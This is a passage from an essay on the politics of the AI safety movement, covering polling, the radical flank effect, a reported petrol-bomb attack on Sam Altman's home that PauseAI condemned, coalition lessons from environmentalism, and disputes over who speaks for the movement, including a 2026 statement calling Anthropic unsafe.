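In a 2025 poll that the article cites, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Campaigners conclude that the issue needs allies, but Leicht could use the same result to argue that the allies would soon forget about it. The local votes on data centers in November 2026 support him, since voters were mostly thinking about electricity and water. His point about changing demands is weaker. It applies to computing thresholds, but a movement could make a more lasting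 demand, such as an independent inspector with the power to stop a release, and leave the technical tests to the inspector. The Brexit campaign also left most of the details to others.

Protesters may also help moderates by making them look reasonable, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Donations to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People rose about tenfold after more confrontational civil rights groups appeared in the early 1960s, according to the textbook chapter. Campos and Schiff think AI safety has missed out on this effect, though they note studies finding that it can also hurt. Leicht replies that it works only when outsiders can tell radicals from moderates, and in AI safety the two groups often have the same donors.

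Guilt by association is a real danger. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the online chat of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety had hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, when recordings surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. *Transformer* argues that organized politics gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate campaigning have led to less violence than one might have feared.

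AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* argues that American environmentalism became partisan largely because its leaders worked with Democrats and neglected sympathetic Republicans. Green groups then took positions on unrelated issues to please their allies. The article recommends recruiting as widely as possible while staying silent on most other issues. This advice supports Sherman's wish for a bigger movement but not his plan to take up every complaint about AI.

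Campos and Schiff compare AI safety to the open-source community, which influenced policy without crowds. Open-source developers had something that companies needed, so legislators could not easily ignore them. AI safety advocates have relied more on personal ties to the companies, which Campos and Schiff liken to environmental activists having oil executives as close friends. These ties helped get company heads to sign the 2023 statement on extinction, but they may make donors reluctant to fund work that is too hostile to the industry.

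The movement quarrelled with AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as bias and might have been natural allies. Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher who had founded an institute, also wanted to slow AI down, but she criticized the 2023 letter calling for a pause because it focused on human extinction.

### Nobody to speak for the whole

When a movement refuses to choose spokespeople, reporters choose them instead, as Freeman saw happen with prominent feminists. The movement had not appointed them, so it could not replace them, and other members resented them for a role they had not always wanted. News reports have treated Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei as voices of AI safety, although Yudkowsky wants companies to stop building frontier models and Amodei runs a company that builds them.

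This disagreement intensified on November 18, 2026, the day Anthropic went public, when the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported the main charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within six days.

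Anthropic's argument against pausing alone may be sound, and its defenders may be right that it takes the danger more seriously than its competitors do. But the company could still be making its competitors go faster, which is the main charge against it.

It is hard to tell whom the statement represented. Some signers were accelerationists, who want AI to advance more quickly and presumably oppose most of the rules that the organizers support. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. A thousand signatures is a lot, but nobody knows how many people belong to the AI safety movement or what those who didn't sign think, whereas Debian could have held a vote of its members.

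The AI safety movement's lack of an agreed representative matters most in negotiations. Unlike a trade association, the movement has nobody who could accept weaker state laws on its behalf in return for a federal regulator. Advocates who signed the September letter against overriding state laws could not promise that others would refuse a worse deal, and a senator who wanted such a deal could quote Anthropic in support of it.

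But when nobody can make commitments for a whole movement, one group's agreement to a deal is also less likely to weaken the others' opposition. In 1994, one organization's consent to the wiretap bill made it much harder for other privacy groups to fight it. In October 2026, by contrast, other advocates felt free to attack Anthropic's draft AI bill as soon as it became public.
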